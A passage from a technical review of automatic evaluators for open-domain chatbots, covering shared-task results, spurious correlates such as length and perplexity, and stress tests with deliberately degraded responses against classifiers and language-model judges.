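| ADAPT Centre | 2 | 31.4 | – | 1.60 |

Hugging Face ranked first on all three automatic measures and second in the human ratings, while the system ranked second on the automatic measures came last in the human ratings. Across the six finalists, the Spearman correlation between the automatic and human rankings is −0.31.

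Perplexity is not to blame for all of this. The organisers ranked each team by its best placing on any of the three measures, and the ADAPT Centre came second because of its F1 score. F1 is such a weak measure that always answering "i am you to do and your is like" would have beaten every entry on it. Among the four finalists with a reported perplexity, the order by perplexity differs from the human order by one swap, a correlation of 0.8. That isn't strong evidence for perplexity, because one random ordering in six would do at least as well, and the comparison leaves out the winner, which had no reported perplexity.

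Dinan and colleagues reread a sample of conversations to find out why Hugging Face had lost. A common complaint was that its chatbot asked too many questions. In 100 conversations it began a reply with a word such as "what" or "how" 107 times, compared with 12 times for people. Perplexity can't detect this habit because it is calculated one word at a time on conversations between people, which don't include the chatbot's own earlier turns. It also doesn't reflect how a chatbot searches for its replies, and Meena gained seven points from changes to that search.

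The second measure resembles the training task for evaluators such as USR, and it also had a weakness. When the organisers added the user's last message to the candidate responses, most of the chatbots they tested picked the real response less often. Dinan and colleagues conclude that these chatbots probably relied too much on words shared with the previous turn.

### Results from the DSTC contests

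Contests with hidden test data are the strictest check on whether an evaluator carries over to new conversations. DSTC10, in 2021, gave nine teams 14 rated datasets for development, including most of those that Yeh and colleagues had used, and then tested their evaluators on five datasets they had not seen. The rules forbade training directly on human ratings. The organisers' baseline averaged two scores, Pang and colleagues' coherence score and the similarity between the response and the previous turn. Zhang and colleagues report these average Spearman correlations:

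| | Development datasets | Hidden test datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Team 1 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Team 5 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Team 8 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Team 7 | 0.52 | 0.02 |

All nine teams did worse on the hidden data. The baseline did slightly better on it, so the hidden datasets can't simply have been harder, and at least part of the teams' drop probably comes from tuning to the development data. Team 7's performance collapsed so completely that it suggests extreme overfitting or a faulty submission. The paper doesn't describe the team's method.

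The three best teams all combined several evaluators, and Team 1's combination included USL-H and DEB. On one hidden dataset, which contained only responses written by people, the baseline's correlation was 0.05 and the best team's was 0.28. This again shows that an evaluator's success can depend heavily on having bad responses to find.

By 2023 the strongest entry no longer relied on small classifiers alone. *Overview of Robust and Multilingual Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Rodríguez-Cantelar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes DSTC11, which tested evaluators in English, Chinese and Spanish. Many of the English responses came from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 and BlenderBot 3. The baseline was much the same as before and used a multilingual GPT-2 to compute likelihood. Its turn-level correlation with human ratings was 0.29 in English, 0.18 in Spanish and 0.08 in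 Chinese. The winning team reached 0.48, 0.59 and 0.39 respectively. Its entries used a masked language model, ratings from ChatGPT and classifiers much like USL-H's, but the published results don't separate their contributions.

The baseline's average correlation for whole conversations was 0.50 over the three languages, but this probably makes it look much better than it was, because it includes a correlation of 0.81 in Spanish, where the test set had only three conversations. Without Spanish the average is 0.35, compared with 0.62 for the winning team. However, in a separate English test of 59 conversations with paraphrased responses, the baseline beat every team on whole conversations, with 0.48 against 0.30 for the runner-up.

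No evaluator in DSTC12, the latest of these contests, used likelihood scores or classifiers trained on manufactured negatives. Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track*, had students talk with six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and rate ten qualities of each conversation. The evaluators had to use open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters. The baseline, a simple prompt asking the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 for ratings from 1 to 5, had the highest average correlation, 0.17. One team, which scored 0.15, had tried prompted models, small models trained on human ratings, and a mixture of the two. The other team used only a prompted model and scored 0.14.

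Even those figures overstate the agreement, because the organisers averaged absolute values in case a team had reversed a scale. A correlation of −0.22 therefore counted as much as one of 0.22. With the signs restored, the averages are about 0.12 for the baseline, 0.06 for the first team and 0.09 for the second. Correlations with overall quality were higher, between 0.31 and 0.38. All the evaluators favoured the Mistral chatbot, which the students ranked much lower. Mendonça and colleagues think this probably explains the large drop in correlations from the development data to the test data.

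### What a correlation can show

A consistently high correlation with human ratings across unfamiliar datasets would be good evidence that an evaluator measures something people care about. The correlation on a single dataset depends on the responses and the raters as well as the evaluator, and it can change a great deal when any of these changes.

If scores and ratings follow normal distributions, an evaluator with a Spearman correlation of 0.76 picks the response that humans rated higher from a random pair about 78% of the time. This falls to 64% at 0.42, USR's correlation on Topical-Chat, and to 52% at 0.06, which is hardly better than guessing.

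Those are pairs drawn from the whole dataset, usually responses to different contexts. A developer more often needs to compare responses to the same context, and there the evaluator may do much worse. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Context | Response | Human rating | Evaluator score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | A | 5 | 0.8 |
| Small talk | B | 4 | 0.9 |
| A hard question | C | 2 | 0.2 |
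| A hard question | D | 1 | 0.3 |

The Spearman correlation is 0.6, which would be excellent on most of the datasets above, yet the evaluator scores the worse response higher in both contexts. It has only learned that small talk is easier to answer than hard questions. Mehri and colleagues suggest asking people to rank several responses to the same context and checking whether the evaluator reproduces their ranking. People also tend to agree more on rankings than on absolute ratings.

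One proposal is to check evaluators for some chatbots against user outcomes instead of human ratings. For example, the developers of a tutoring chatbot can test students before and after a lesson, then check whether an evaluator's scores predict how much the students learned.

A correlation between an evaluator's scores and human ratings doesn't show why they agree. If raters on one dataset prefer longer responses, an evaluator that mostly measures length will correlate with their ratings, but it will fail on a dataset whose raters prefer short ones.

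## Whether length, perplexity and word overlap explain the agreement

On some dialogue datasets, a response's length and its perplexity without the context correlate with human ratings about as well as trained evaluators' scores do, although neither measure takes the conversation into account. The evaluators' scores also tend to rise or fall with these two features, so some of their agreement with human ratings may come from length and perplexity rather than from how well the response fits the conversation. The published figures imply that the two features can't explain all of the agreement.

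### What makes a correlation spurious

Suppose every bad response in a test is ungrammatical and every good one is well written. A grammar checker would then agree closely with human ratings without judging whether any response fits its conversation. If John proposes seeing a movie and the possible replies are "Great, which one?" and "Movie see a go", the checker would pick the right one. If the second reply were "Lima is in Peru" instead, the checker would have no basis for choosing, because both replies are grammatical.

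*Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) uses a similar example and calls such a feature a spurious correlate, meaning that it correlates with human ratings in the data researchers normally test on but not in a carefully constructed test set. An evaluator is spuriously correlated with the feature if its scores agree with human ratings on the normal data but not on the constructed set, where the scores still follow the feature. Grammar is a real part of quality, but it is spurious here because the normal data contain no well-written bad responses.

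### Two simple measures against three trained evaluators

Durmus and colleagues tested three evaluators: DialogRPT, trained on Reddit votes and replies; MAUDE, trained on damaged and misplaced responses; and USL-H, which combines classifiers for separate qualities. They compared these with each response's length, its GPT-2 perplexity computed without the context, and a simple combination of the two.

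On Topical-Chat, neither length nor perplexity alone beat any of the three evaluators, but the combination agreed with human ratings significantly better than all of them. On PersonaChat it came close to USL-H, the best evaluator there. On DailyDialog, perplexity alone did about as well as USL-H. These are the Spearman correlations of the evaluators' scores with the ratings and with the simple measures:

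| Evaluator | Dataset | Human ratings | Length | Perplexity | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USL-H | PersonaChat | 0.496 | 0.506 | 0.092 | 0.469 |
| USL-H | Topical-Chat | 0.318 | 0.359 | 0.037 | 0.355 |
| USL-H | DailyDialog | 0.094 | −0.208 | 0.048 | −0.236 |
| MAUDE | PersonaChat | 0.303 | −0.089 | 0.373 | 0.137 |
| MAUDE | Topical-Chat | 0.135 | −0.191 | 0.243 | −0.148 |
| MAUDE | DailyDialog | −0.074 | 0.102 | −0.076 | 0.033 |
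| DialogRPT | PersonaChat | −0.033 | 0.086 | −0.017 | 0.068 |
| DialogRPT | Topical-Chat | 0.117 | 0.272 | −0.011 | 0.276 |
| DialogRPT | DailyDialog | 0.025 | 0.359 | −0.182 | 0.270 |

In every row, the evaluator's scores correlate more strongly with at least one simple measure than with the human ratings, if signs are ignored. But this comparison is somewhat unfair to the evaluators, because human ratings contain noise and length doesn't. If noise limits any correlation with the PersonaChat ratings to 0.9, USL-H's correlation of 0.496 with those ratings would be about 0.55 without the noise, which is higher than its correlation of 0.506 with length.

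Perplexity's tie with USL-H on DailyDialog means little, because USL-H hardly worked on this dataset. The evaluators' correlations with human ratings there closely match those that Yeh and colleagues found on GRADE's 300 DailyDialog responses, where USL-H's correlation of 0.09 did not differ significantly from zero.

### Which way perplexity points

Durmus and colleagues don't state whether they reversed the sign of perplexity, as evaluators do when they treat low perplexity as good. The table suggests they didn't. GPT-2 usually assigns higher perplexity to short texts, so an evaluator that favours long responses should tend to correlate negatively with unreversed perplexity. The perplexity and length columns have opposite signs in seven of the nine rows.

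If that is right, MAUDE's 0.373 on PersonaChat means it gave higher scores to less predictable responses, the opposite of what Pang and colleagues' evaluator does. This is plausible because MAUDE's negative training examples included responses from an older chatbot, which were probably quite predictable.

It would also help explain why length and perplexity, two weak measures, did so well together on Topical-Chat. People wrote the best-rated responses in that dataset, and those responses apparently had high perplexity under GPT-2. Neither measure alone identifies them well, since a chatbot's reply can have high perplexity just because it is short, and a chatbot can also write a long string of stock phrases. A response that is both long and unpredictable is more likely to be a person's, so the combination may have worked mainly by detecting human-written responses.

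### Shortcut or shared preference

A correlation with length doesn't prove that an evaluator uses length. If longer responses are better, even a perfect evaluator's scores will rise with length.

Whether people prefer longer responses depends on the data. Lowe and colleagues found that human ratings of Twitter replies were roughly independent of length. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in many languages, people chose the longer of two answers slightly more often than the shorter one, and they favored length slightly more than language models did on the same task. *EmPO* (2024), a study of empathetic chatbots, reports that length affected both the automatic scores and the human ratings. One chatbot's responses averaged 152 characters and the human-written ones 65, so the team added a version of the chatbot limited to about 75 characters.

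Partial correlation is one way to separate the two explanations. It estimates how well an evaluator E would agree with human ratings H if length L had no linear relation to either:

partial = (r_EH − r_EL × r_HL) / √((1 − r_EL²)(1 − r_HL²)).

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* controls for answer length when comparing human ratings of 300 answers with the scores from two small language models. Qwen2.5-7B's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.340 with the human ratings. Length had a correlation of −0.108 with the model's scores and 0.159 with the ratings. Controlling for length slightly raised the correlation between scores and ratings, to 0.364. For Llama 3 8B, it lowered the correlation from 0.275 to 0.265. Length therefore explained almost none of the agreement for either model.

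The same formula limits how much of USL-H's agreement with human ratings on PersonaChat could be due to length. Durmus and colleagues give no separate figure for length's agreement with those ratings, but none of the simple measures reached USL-H's 0.496. Even if length had reached it, USL-H's partial correlation would still be about 0.33. Controlling for the combination instead gives a minimum of about 0.34. At least part of USL-H's agreement must come from something else, though that could be another shortcut, such as words shared with the context.

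On DailyDialog, DialogRPT's scores had a correlation of 0.359 with length and almost none with the ratings. A shared preference can't explain that, so this is the table's clearest sign of an evaluator following length. USL-H's correlation with length is positive on two datasets and negative on the third, so it doesn't seem to favor long responses consistently. On Topical-Chat, MAUDE's scores tended to fall as the combination rose, while the human ratings tended to rise, so the combination doesn't explain MAUDE's slight agreement with people there.

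Partial correlation can also remove too much. If giving a reason makes a response both better and longer, controlling for length discards some of the quality that the evaluator was right to reward. Comparing equally long responses to the same context avoids part of this problem. If an evaluator picks the higher-rated response as often among these pairs as among pairs of unequal length, it isn't relying on length.

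Researchers can also test the effect of length by changing it. *POSSCORE* (2021), which introduces an evaluator based on word classes such as nouns and verbs, doubled the length of every bad response by repeating its content, and the evaluator's results hardly changed. But repetition is a fault, so an evaluator that penalises it could pass this test and still favour long responses. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes a cleaner test, using school maths answers that are correct whether short or long. An older reward model favoured wordy answers, while some newer ones favoured short answers.

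### Copied words and supported claims

Some chatbots receive a text, such as a Wikipedia passage, and should base their responses on it. A response is grounded if the text supports what it states. Durmus and colleagues compared two evaluators of groundedness with two measures of word overlap. Coverage is the percentage of the response's words that also occur in the text, and density is the average length of the passages copied from it. On conversations from a collection called Wizard of Wikipedia, both measures agreed with human judgements significantly better than the evaluators did:

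| Evaluator | Density | Coverage | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI+Adv | 0.514 | 0.451 | 0.373 |
| USL-H | 0.515 | 0.467 | 0.298 |

MNLI+Adv is the more relevant case, because its developers trained it to judge whether a text supports a response. USL-H's classifiers measure other qualities.

A response that repeats its source text word for word can hardly contradict it, so copying is a natural sign of groundedness. But a response can also reuse words from the text and get the facts wrong. In an example from *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021), the text mentioned *Pokémon* and, separately, named Ringo Starr as a narrator of *Thomas the Tank Engine*. The chatbot responded that Ringo Starr created *Pokémon*.

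Dziri and colleagues collected about 12,000 responses from four chatbots and had three annotators judge whether the supplied text supported each one. They divided the responses into three groups by density, which is how much a response copies from the text, so comparing responses within a group roughly controls for copying. Under every similarity score they tested, unsupported responses that copied a lot scored higher on average than supported responses that paraphrased. The same was true of Q², which checks a response by generating questions and looking for the answers in the text. However, among responses that copied little, Q² still scored supported ones clearly above unsupported ones, so it didn't measure copying alone.

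This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the dialogue correlations. Durmus and colleagues' definition requires a constructed dataset, but for dialogue they used only existing ones. They therefore write only that the evaluators "may be relying upon spurious correlations".

### Checks on newer evaluators

Later studies have run similar checks on large language models used as evaluators, mostly outside casual conversation. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes a bias from a shared preference by subtracting the human score from the evaluator's score and correlating the difference with the likelihood of the text. If people and the evaluator favour predictable text to the same degree, the difference shouldn't depend on likelihood. But GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both overrated likely text and underrated unlikely text on two tasks, describing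 data in words and correcting grammar.

*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found that language models tended to rate news summaries lower when the original article had a high perplexity. Experts' ratings of the same summaries showed no such relation. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that length can also matter when language models compare answers to the same medical question.

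*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) gives a more favourable result. It compares a small model trained only on 13 surface features of a summary with small models trained on the internal activations of a large language model. The surface model's agreement with experts was 0.138 for coherence and zero or negative for the three other qualities. The activation models' agreement was at least 0.54 higher in all eight comparisons. The surface features therefore can't explain these results, but length was deliberately left out of them. The features also describe only the summary, so they don't measure how much of it comes from the article.

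*On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* (2024) points out that benchmarks for dialogue evaluators still emphasise fluency, which modern chatbots seldom lack.

### Training an evaluator to ignore a feature

Durmus and colleagues also tried to build an evaluator that doesn't depend on a spurious correlate, in this case density, but for summaries rather than dialogue. The evaluator judges faithfulness, meaning whether the article supports the summary.

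A language model called Electra first turns the article and summary into an internal representation. One predictor uses the representation to estimate faithfulness, and a second uses it to estimate density. The second predictor learns to be as accurate as possible, but training changes Electra in the opposite direction, to make density harder to predict. In effect, Electra minimises

faithfulness loss − λ × density loss.

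The weight λ rises gradually from 0 to 1 so that Electra learns the main task first. This method is called adversarial training because Electra and the density predictor have opposing training objectives.

The correlation between the evaluator's scores and density was 0.28, compared with 0.59 and 0.76 for two earlier evaluators, FactCC and DAE. Durmus and colleagues then took pairs from 16 summarisation systems and checked how often each evaluator identified the more faithful system. They also looked separately at systems that were highly faithful and copied relatively little:

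| | All pairs | Faithful systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Density alone | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| Electra without the density predictor | 77.9% | 27.7% |
| Electra with adversarial training | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the earlier evaluators did worse than chance on the second group. They probably kept favouring the systems that copied more, which in this group were usually the less faithful ones. Adversarial training more than doubled Electra's accuracy on this group, but only to 59.2%, which is modestly better than guessing.

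A dialogue version could replace density with length or perplexity, but Durmus and colleagues didn't test one. It might work less well, because longer responses are sometimes better. Work on reward models suggests that this problem is real. *ODIN* (2024) splits a reward model's output into a length part and a quality part, so that developers can use only the quality part. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a test of this kind of separation and of another method, which balances the lengths in the training data. Both methods weakened the link between reward and length but made the models less accurate at predicting human preferences overall. The failure rate more than doubled on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

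## Tests with deliberately bad responses

Researchers can test whether an evaluator detects a particular fault by making a response with that fault and comparing its score with that of a good response to the same context. Correlation with human ratings can't show this if none of the rated responses contains the fault. If John suggests watching a movie and the good reply is "Great, which one?", the bad reply could be the same words in reverse, a remark about an actor's divorce, or John's own sentence repeated. The test needs no human ratings because whoever makes the bad response already knows that it is worse. Because both responses are to the same context, an evaluator can't do well just by detecting which contexts are easy to answer.

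### ADEM and the order of words

In *Re-evaluating ADEM*, Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019) ran such a test on ADEM, the evaluator that Lowe and colleagues had trained on human ratings. They took Twitter conversations whose last response crowdworkers had rated at least 4 out of 5, and altered each of those responses by a simple rule. ADEM also needs a reference response, and they used the unaltered response, which should have strongly favored the original.

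| Response | Mean ADEM score | Scored above the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.75 | – |
| Punctuation removed | 2.85 | 64.4% |
| 25 common words, such as "the", removed | 2.80 | 60.3% |
| Words replaced by synonyms | 2.83 | 68.0% |
| Words shuffled | 2.73 | 47.0% |
| Words in reverse order | 2.75 | 48.7% |
| Only the nouns kept | 2.73 | 50.6% |
| "fantastic! how are you?" | 3.18 | 86.9% |

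The first three changes hardly make a response worse. People rated 150 responses without punctuation 4.83 on average, and responses without the 25 common words 4.6. An evaluator that ignored punctuation would therefore be nearly right. Oddly, ADEM's scores often rose, but the average rise was only 0.10 on a five-point scale.

The results for shuffled and reversed words are more serious. The damaged response scored higher than the original almost half the time, as it would if the damage moved the score up or down at random. ADEM would also have given a chatbot that answered everything with "fantastic! how are you?" a higher average score than the people who wrote the originals. A chatbot that just repeated the context would have outscored them too, with an average of 3.03.

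ADEM's scores for the original responses, all of which people had rated highly, had a standard deviation of only 0.34. Lowe and colleagues had attributed such tightly clustered scores to their squared-error loss. Sai and colleagues add a geometric explanation based on conicity, the average cosine similarity between each vector in a set and the set's mean. Conicity is 1 when all the vectors point the same way, and it was 0.59 for ADEM's vectors of 200,000 Twitter responses. Sai and colleagues trace this to the way ADEM's formula multiplies vectors together. This can't be the whole explanation, because larger values in the matrices M and N would spread the scores out even if the vectors still pointed in similar directions.

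They also point out a more basic limit, which is that ADEM's score is a linear function of the response's vector once the context and reference are fixed. A response whose vector lies halfway between two others must therefore score halfway between them. If two good but very different replies both score 4, a bad reply whose vector lies on the line between theirs also scores 4.

### Irrelevant responses on the right topic

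An evaluator that uses word order should easily detect a reversed sentence. *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (2020) introduced a harder test, DailyDialog++. It has about 19,000 contexts with five relevant responses each. For about 11,000 of those contexts, people also wrote five irrelevant responses that share words or ideas with the context.

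Gupta and colleagues reproduce an example in which Steven tells Julia that he has made her a proposal five times and wants to share the rest of his life with her. One of the written responses is "Follow these five tips, and you'll write a winning project proposal every time." It repeats "five" and "proposal" from Steven's message but doesn't answer him. A random response to the same context, "It's better to go somewhere else", shares no such words with it.

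The five relevant responses also served as multiple references for BLEU and similar metrics. This made the metrics better at separating relevant responses from random ones, but they still performed much worse than trained classifiers.

The DailyDialog++ team trained DEB, a model based on BERT, on Reddit conversations and then on DailyDialog++, at first with random negatives only. DEB classified 88.27% of all test responses correctly when the bad ones were random, but only 66.75% when people had written the bad ones.

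A confusion matrix, which counts the correct and incorrect decisions for each class, shows where the errors were. DEB accepted 5,011 of 5,700 relevant responses, 646 of 5,700 random ones and 3,101 of 5,700 written ones. As percentages, with three other classifiers trained on random negatives:

| Evaluator | Relevant accepted | Random accepted | Written accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-RUBER | 93% | 44% | 73% |
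| RUBER | 78% | 21% | 48% |
| RUBER-Large, a bigger version | 82% | 17% | 44% |
| DEB | 88% | 11% | 54% |

DEB's accuracy of 66.75% overstates how well it rejects irrelevant responses, because half of the test consists of relevant responses, most of which it accepted. On the written irrelevant responses alone, it was right slightly less than half the time. DEB was the best of the four at rejecting random responses but only third best at rejecting written ones, so doing well on the easier random responses doesn't guarantee doing well on the written ones.

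Additional training on Reddit conversations raised DEB's accuracy from 72.65% to 84.16% in tests with random responses, but only from 58.10% to 59.82% in tests with responses written to be bad.

The team also repeated some of the changes from the ADEM study. DEB accepted 60% of relevant responses with their word order reversed, and BERT-RUBER accepted 80%, probably in part because its max pooling discards word order. When the team removed all the stop words, DEB accepted 86% of the responses and BERT-RUBER accepted 29%. Responses without stop words are still understandable, and Sai and colleagues' raters had given similar ones an average of 4.2 out of 5.

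### Training on the written responses

The obvious remedy is to include written irrelevant responses in the training data. These are the accuracies on the two tests, one with random and one with written bad responses:

| Negatives in training | DEB, random | DEB, written | RUBER-Large, random | RUBER-Large, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.3% | 66.8% | 82.4% | 68.9% |
| Written | 86.2% | 82.0% | 64.0% | 90.5% |
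| Both | 88.7% | 92.7% | 79.9% | 86.5% |

Adding the written responses for just 100 contexts produced much of the gain, raising the share that DEB rejected from 45.6% to 70.9%.

Training on DailyDialog++ changed DEB's internal vectors accordingly. Before this training, the relevant responses to a context had an average conicity of 0.89. Adding random responses lowered this to 0.59, but adding written bad responses lowered it only to 0.74, so the written ones lay closer to the relevant ones. After training, the figures were 0.37 with random responses and 0.35 with written ones, and DEB separated both kinds from the relevant responses about equally well.

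After training only on bad responses written by people, RUBER-Large handled those very well but did much worse with random ones. A random response usually fits the context less well than one on the right topic, so a classifier that judged fit should find it easier to reject. BERT-RUBER showed the same pattern, with 60.5% on the random test and 87.7% on the written one. Both classifiers had apparently learned habits of the people who wrote the bad responses. Training on both kinds of bad response prevents the drop on random ones, but part of the gain on written ones may still come from recognising those habits.

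Comparing DEB's scores with human ratings of chatbot responses is a better check. On responses from five chatbots, DEB's Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.52, compared with 0.26 for RUBER-Large and 0.01 for BERT-RUBER. DEB also did comparatively well on the harder datasets that Yeh and colleagues used.

### Bad responses made by machine

Paying people to write bad responses is expensive, so Gupta and colleagues generated them automatically in two ways. Their mask-and-fill method takes a real response, another turn from the conversation, or a search result, and blanks out at least two stretches of it. A version of GPT-2 then fills the blanks as if the text belonged to an unrelated conversation. For example, a hotel guest might say that they enjoyed the marriage. The program doesn't restore the original words, and it makes closely related words 100 times less probable, to avoid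 producing an acceptable response by accident.

The keyword method takes one to three keywords from the real conversation and replaces some of them with related words. It then gives GPT-2 these keywords and an unrelated conversation, and has it write a response. For "How long did it take you to get your license?", the method produced "We will bring our license and documents", which GPT-2 had written for a conversation about visiting a park.

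Gupta and colleagues trained the same BERT classifier on five random negatives per context plus five of another kind. They tested it on DailyDialog++ and on 1,500 rated responses, most of them from chatbots:

| Added negatives | Accuracy, written test | Accuracy, random test | Spearman with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| More random ones | 77.8% | 89.3% | 0.31 |
| Responses altered by fixed rules | 77.2% | 88.6% | 0.39 |
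| Search results | 84.4% | 87.7% | 0.35 |
| Mask-and-fill | 87.5% | 88.3% | 0.36 |
| Keyword method | 87.0% | 89.3% | 0.40 |
| Written by people | 91.2% | 88.0% | 0.37 |

On the test with human-written responses, mask-and-fill produced about 70% of the improvement that human-written examples did, without any annotation. The human-written examples had an advantage on this test because the same kind of annotators wrote the test responses, following the same instructions.

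The methods rank differently in the last column, which shows correlation with human ratings. The fixed rules, which swap pronouns, names or numbers or negate a sentence, didn't help on the test with human-written responses, but they raised this correlation almost as much as the best method did. Gupta and colleagues suggest that chatbots' mistakes resemble these small inconsistencies more than they resemble the bad responses people invent. People may find it hard to imitate a chatbot that replies as the wrong speaker or strings words together badly. The researchers found no examples of poor language among the human-written responses in DailyDialog++.

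Even the classifier trained only on random negatives did better on the written test than DEB had (77.8% against 66.75%). One reason may be that it was trained on two negatives for every relevant response, which makes a classifier more likely to reject responses. But this also makes it more likely to reject good ones, and all the classifiers tended to give low scores to good but indirect replies, such as "It is supposed to rain this week" to an invitation to a concert. Tests with only bad responses can't detect this error, because an evaluator that gave every response a low score would pass them perfectly.

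### Four kinds of bad response

Vasselli and colleagues tested newer evaluators with simple changes in 2025. They used 100 conversations from DailyDialog and 60 from Topical-Chat, and made 19 or 20 bad responses for each:

- the reference response with a speaker label in front of it, such as the word "teacher" and a colon, a trick already known to raise DialogRPT's scores
- a fixed reply, such as "Hello", "I don't know" or ADEM's favourite, "fantastic! how are you?"
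- the reference made ungrammatical, for instance by shuffling its words or keeping only the nouns
- the previous turn repeated, either alone or in front of the reference, or in Topical-Chat one of the supplied facts repeated

They left DialogRPT out of this part because it agreed so poorly with human ratings. Besides UniEval, they tested several large language models, which they prompted to rate a response's content, grammar, relevance and overall quality from 1 to 5. Direct scoring uses the ratings that the model writes. Weighted scoring uses the probability P(v) that the model assigns to each rating v:

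score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5).

The table gives the share of cases in which the evaluator scored the bad response at least as high as the reference. The first five columns of figures are for DailyDialog. "GPT-4" is the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

| Evaluator | Speaker label | Fixed reply | Ungrammatical | Repeated context | Average | Average, Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
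| UniEval | 7% | 6% | 3% | 76% | 23% | 1% |
| Llama 2, direct | 32% | 10% | 11% | 40% | 23% | 10% |
| Mixtral, direct | 32% | 6% | 10% | 43% | 23% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5, direct | 11% | 4% | 6% | 48% | 17% | 14% |
| GPT-3.5, weighted | 1% | 4% | 3% | 39% | 12% | 3% |
| GPT-4, direct | 27% | 2% | 5% | 6% | 10% | 1% |
| GPT-4, weighted | 3% | 3% | 1% | 5% | 3% | 1% |

UniEval, Llama 2 and Mixtral all average 23%, but most of UniEval's failures were on repetitions, while the other two also failed often on speaker labels.

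UniEval's vulnerability to repetition fits the theory of classifiers trained on random negatives, since a copied turn is strongly associated with its context. But the theory doesn't explain why repetition fooled UniEval in 76% of cases on DailyDialog and only 4% on Topical-Chat. Vasselli and colleagues suggest that Topical-Chat's longer responses, which average 23 tokens compared with 8 for DailyDialog, make it easier to tell relevant content from irrelevant. Another possible reason is that UniEval was trained on examples made from Topical-Chat. A third is that on DailyDialog the researchers had to drop the question about whether a response uses the supplied facts, which a copied turn may often fail.

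Length alone would not explain the results for GPT-3.5. With direct scoring, repetition fooled it in 48% of cases on DailyDialog and 40% on Topical-Chat. With weighted scoring, the difference between the datasets was much larger, at 39% on DailyDialog and 9% on Topical-Chat.

Some of the failures are debatable. Removing punctuation caused GPT-4 to fail in 19% of cases with direct scoring, which accounts for more than half of its failures on ungrammatical responses. Sai and colleagues' raters also barely minded missing punctuation, so the test penalises an evaluator for matching human judgement.

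### Agreement and robustness come apart

An evaluator is robust if bad responses seldom fool it. An evaluator that agrees more closely with human ratings is not necessarily more robust. On DailyDialog, GPT-4's direct scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.562 with overall human ratings, compared with 0.526 for its weighted scores. But bad responses fooled the direct version in 10% of cases and the weighted version in 3%.

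Most of that gap comes from speaker labels, and Vasselli and colleagues attribute it to ties. For example, GPT-4 might assign the reference a probability of 0.9 for a rating of 5 and 0.1 for a rating of 4. When a speaker label is added before the response, those probabilities might become 0.6 and 0.4. The weighted scores would be 4.9 and 4.6, correctly ranking the reference higher. The direct rating would be 5 both times, and the test counts a tie as a failure.

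Ties may also have raised the direct version's correlation, because common forms of Kendall correlation adjust for tied pairs in a way that can favour coarse scores. The two GPT-4 versions may therefore score responses similarly and differ mainly in how fine-grained their scores are. Still, a developer can't use tied scores to choose the better of two responses.

Comparisons on Topical-Chat show more clearly that evaluators with similar correlations with human ratings can differ in how often bad responses fool them. GPT-3.5's direct scores had a correlation of 0.473, and bad responses fooled them in 14% of cases. Its weighted scores had a correlation of 0.474 but were fooled in only 3% of cases. UniEval, an entirely different and much smaller model, had a correlation of 0.487 and was fooled in 1% of cases.

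Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, found a similar split between two models from different companies. They worsened single responses from DailyDialog and PersonaChat in seven ways and counted how often an evaluator lowered its score by more than a set margin:

| | ChatGPT | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average Pearson correlation | 0.554 | 0.541 |
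| Random response noticed | 39% | 62% |
| Contradiction noticed | 10% | 53% |
| Repeated words noticed | 14% | 13% |
| Unnatural paraphrase noticed | 45% | 31% |
| Average over all changes | 23% | 40% |

ChatGPT's scores agreed slightly better with the ratings, but it detected far fewer of the changes. GPT-4 had supplied many of the ratings, but ChatGPT kept its small lead, 0.479 against 0.452, when Zhang and colleagues used only human ratings. ChatGPT may have ranked more pairs correctly than the table suggests, because an evaluator gets no credit for putting two responses in the right order if their scores are too close together.

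If none of the rated responses copies the previous turn, an evaluator can give copies a perfect score without affecting its correlation with human ratings. Conversely, an evaluator can reject every scrambled sentence and still be unable to tell a good reply from a mediocre one.

### Realistic mistakes are harder to make

Today's chatbots rarely shuffle their words, put "teacher" in front of a reply or repeat the user's last sentence, so an evaluator that fails on such responses may still judge ordinary ones well. The weakness matters more when a program searches for responses that score well. Passing these tests shows even less about how an evaluator will judge ordinary responses, because the tests cover only the faults that the researchers thought of.

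A score may change for reasons other than the fault. *MAWILE* (2026), a toolkit for checking evaluators based on language models, therefore measures two other rates alongside the detection of faults. On one dataset, GPT-5.6 Luna detected 62.9% of the deliberate degradations. It changed its judgement after 6.0% of the edits that kept the meaning, and in 2.3% of cases when it judged the same item again. It missed more than a third of the degradations, but its detection rate was well above its noise.

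Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model, did worse on a related test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). Mistral-7B wrote one response to satisfy a given criterion and another to violate it, and Qwen2.5-7B judged each separately. Its verdicts favored the response written to satisfy the criterion in 37.7% of 493 pairs and the one written to violate it in 17.8%. It gave both responses the same verdict in the remaining 44.4%.

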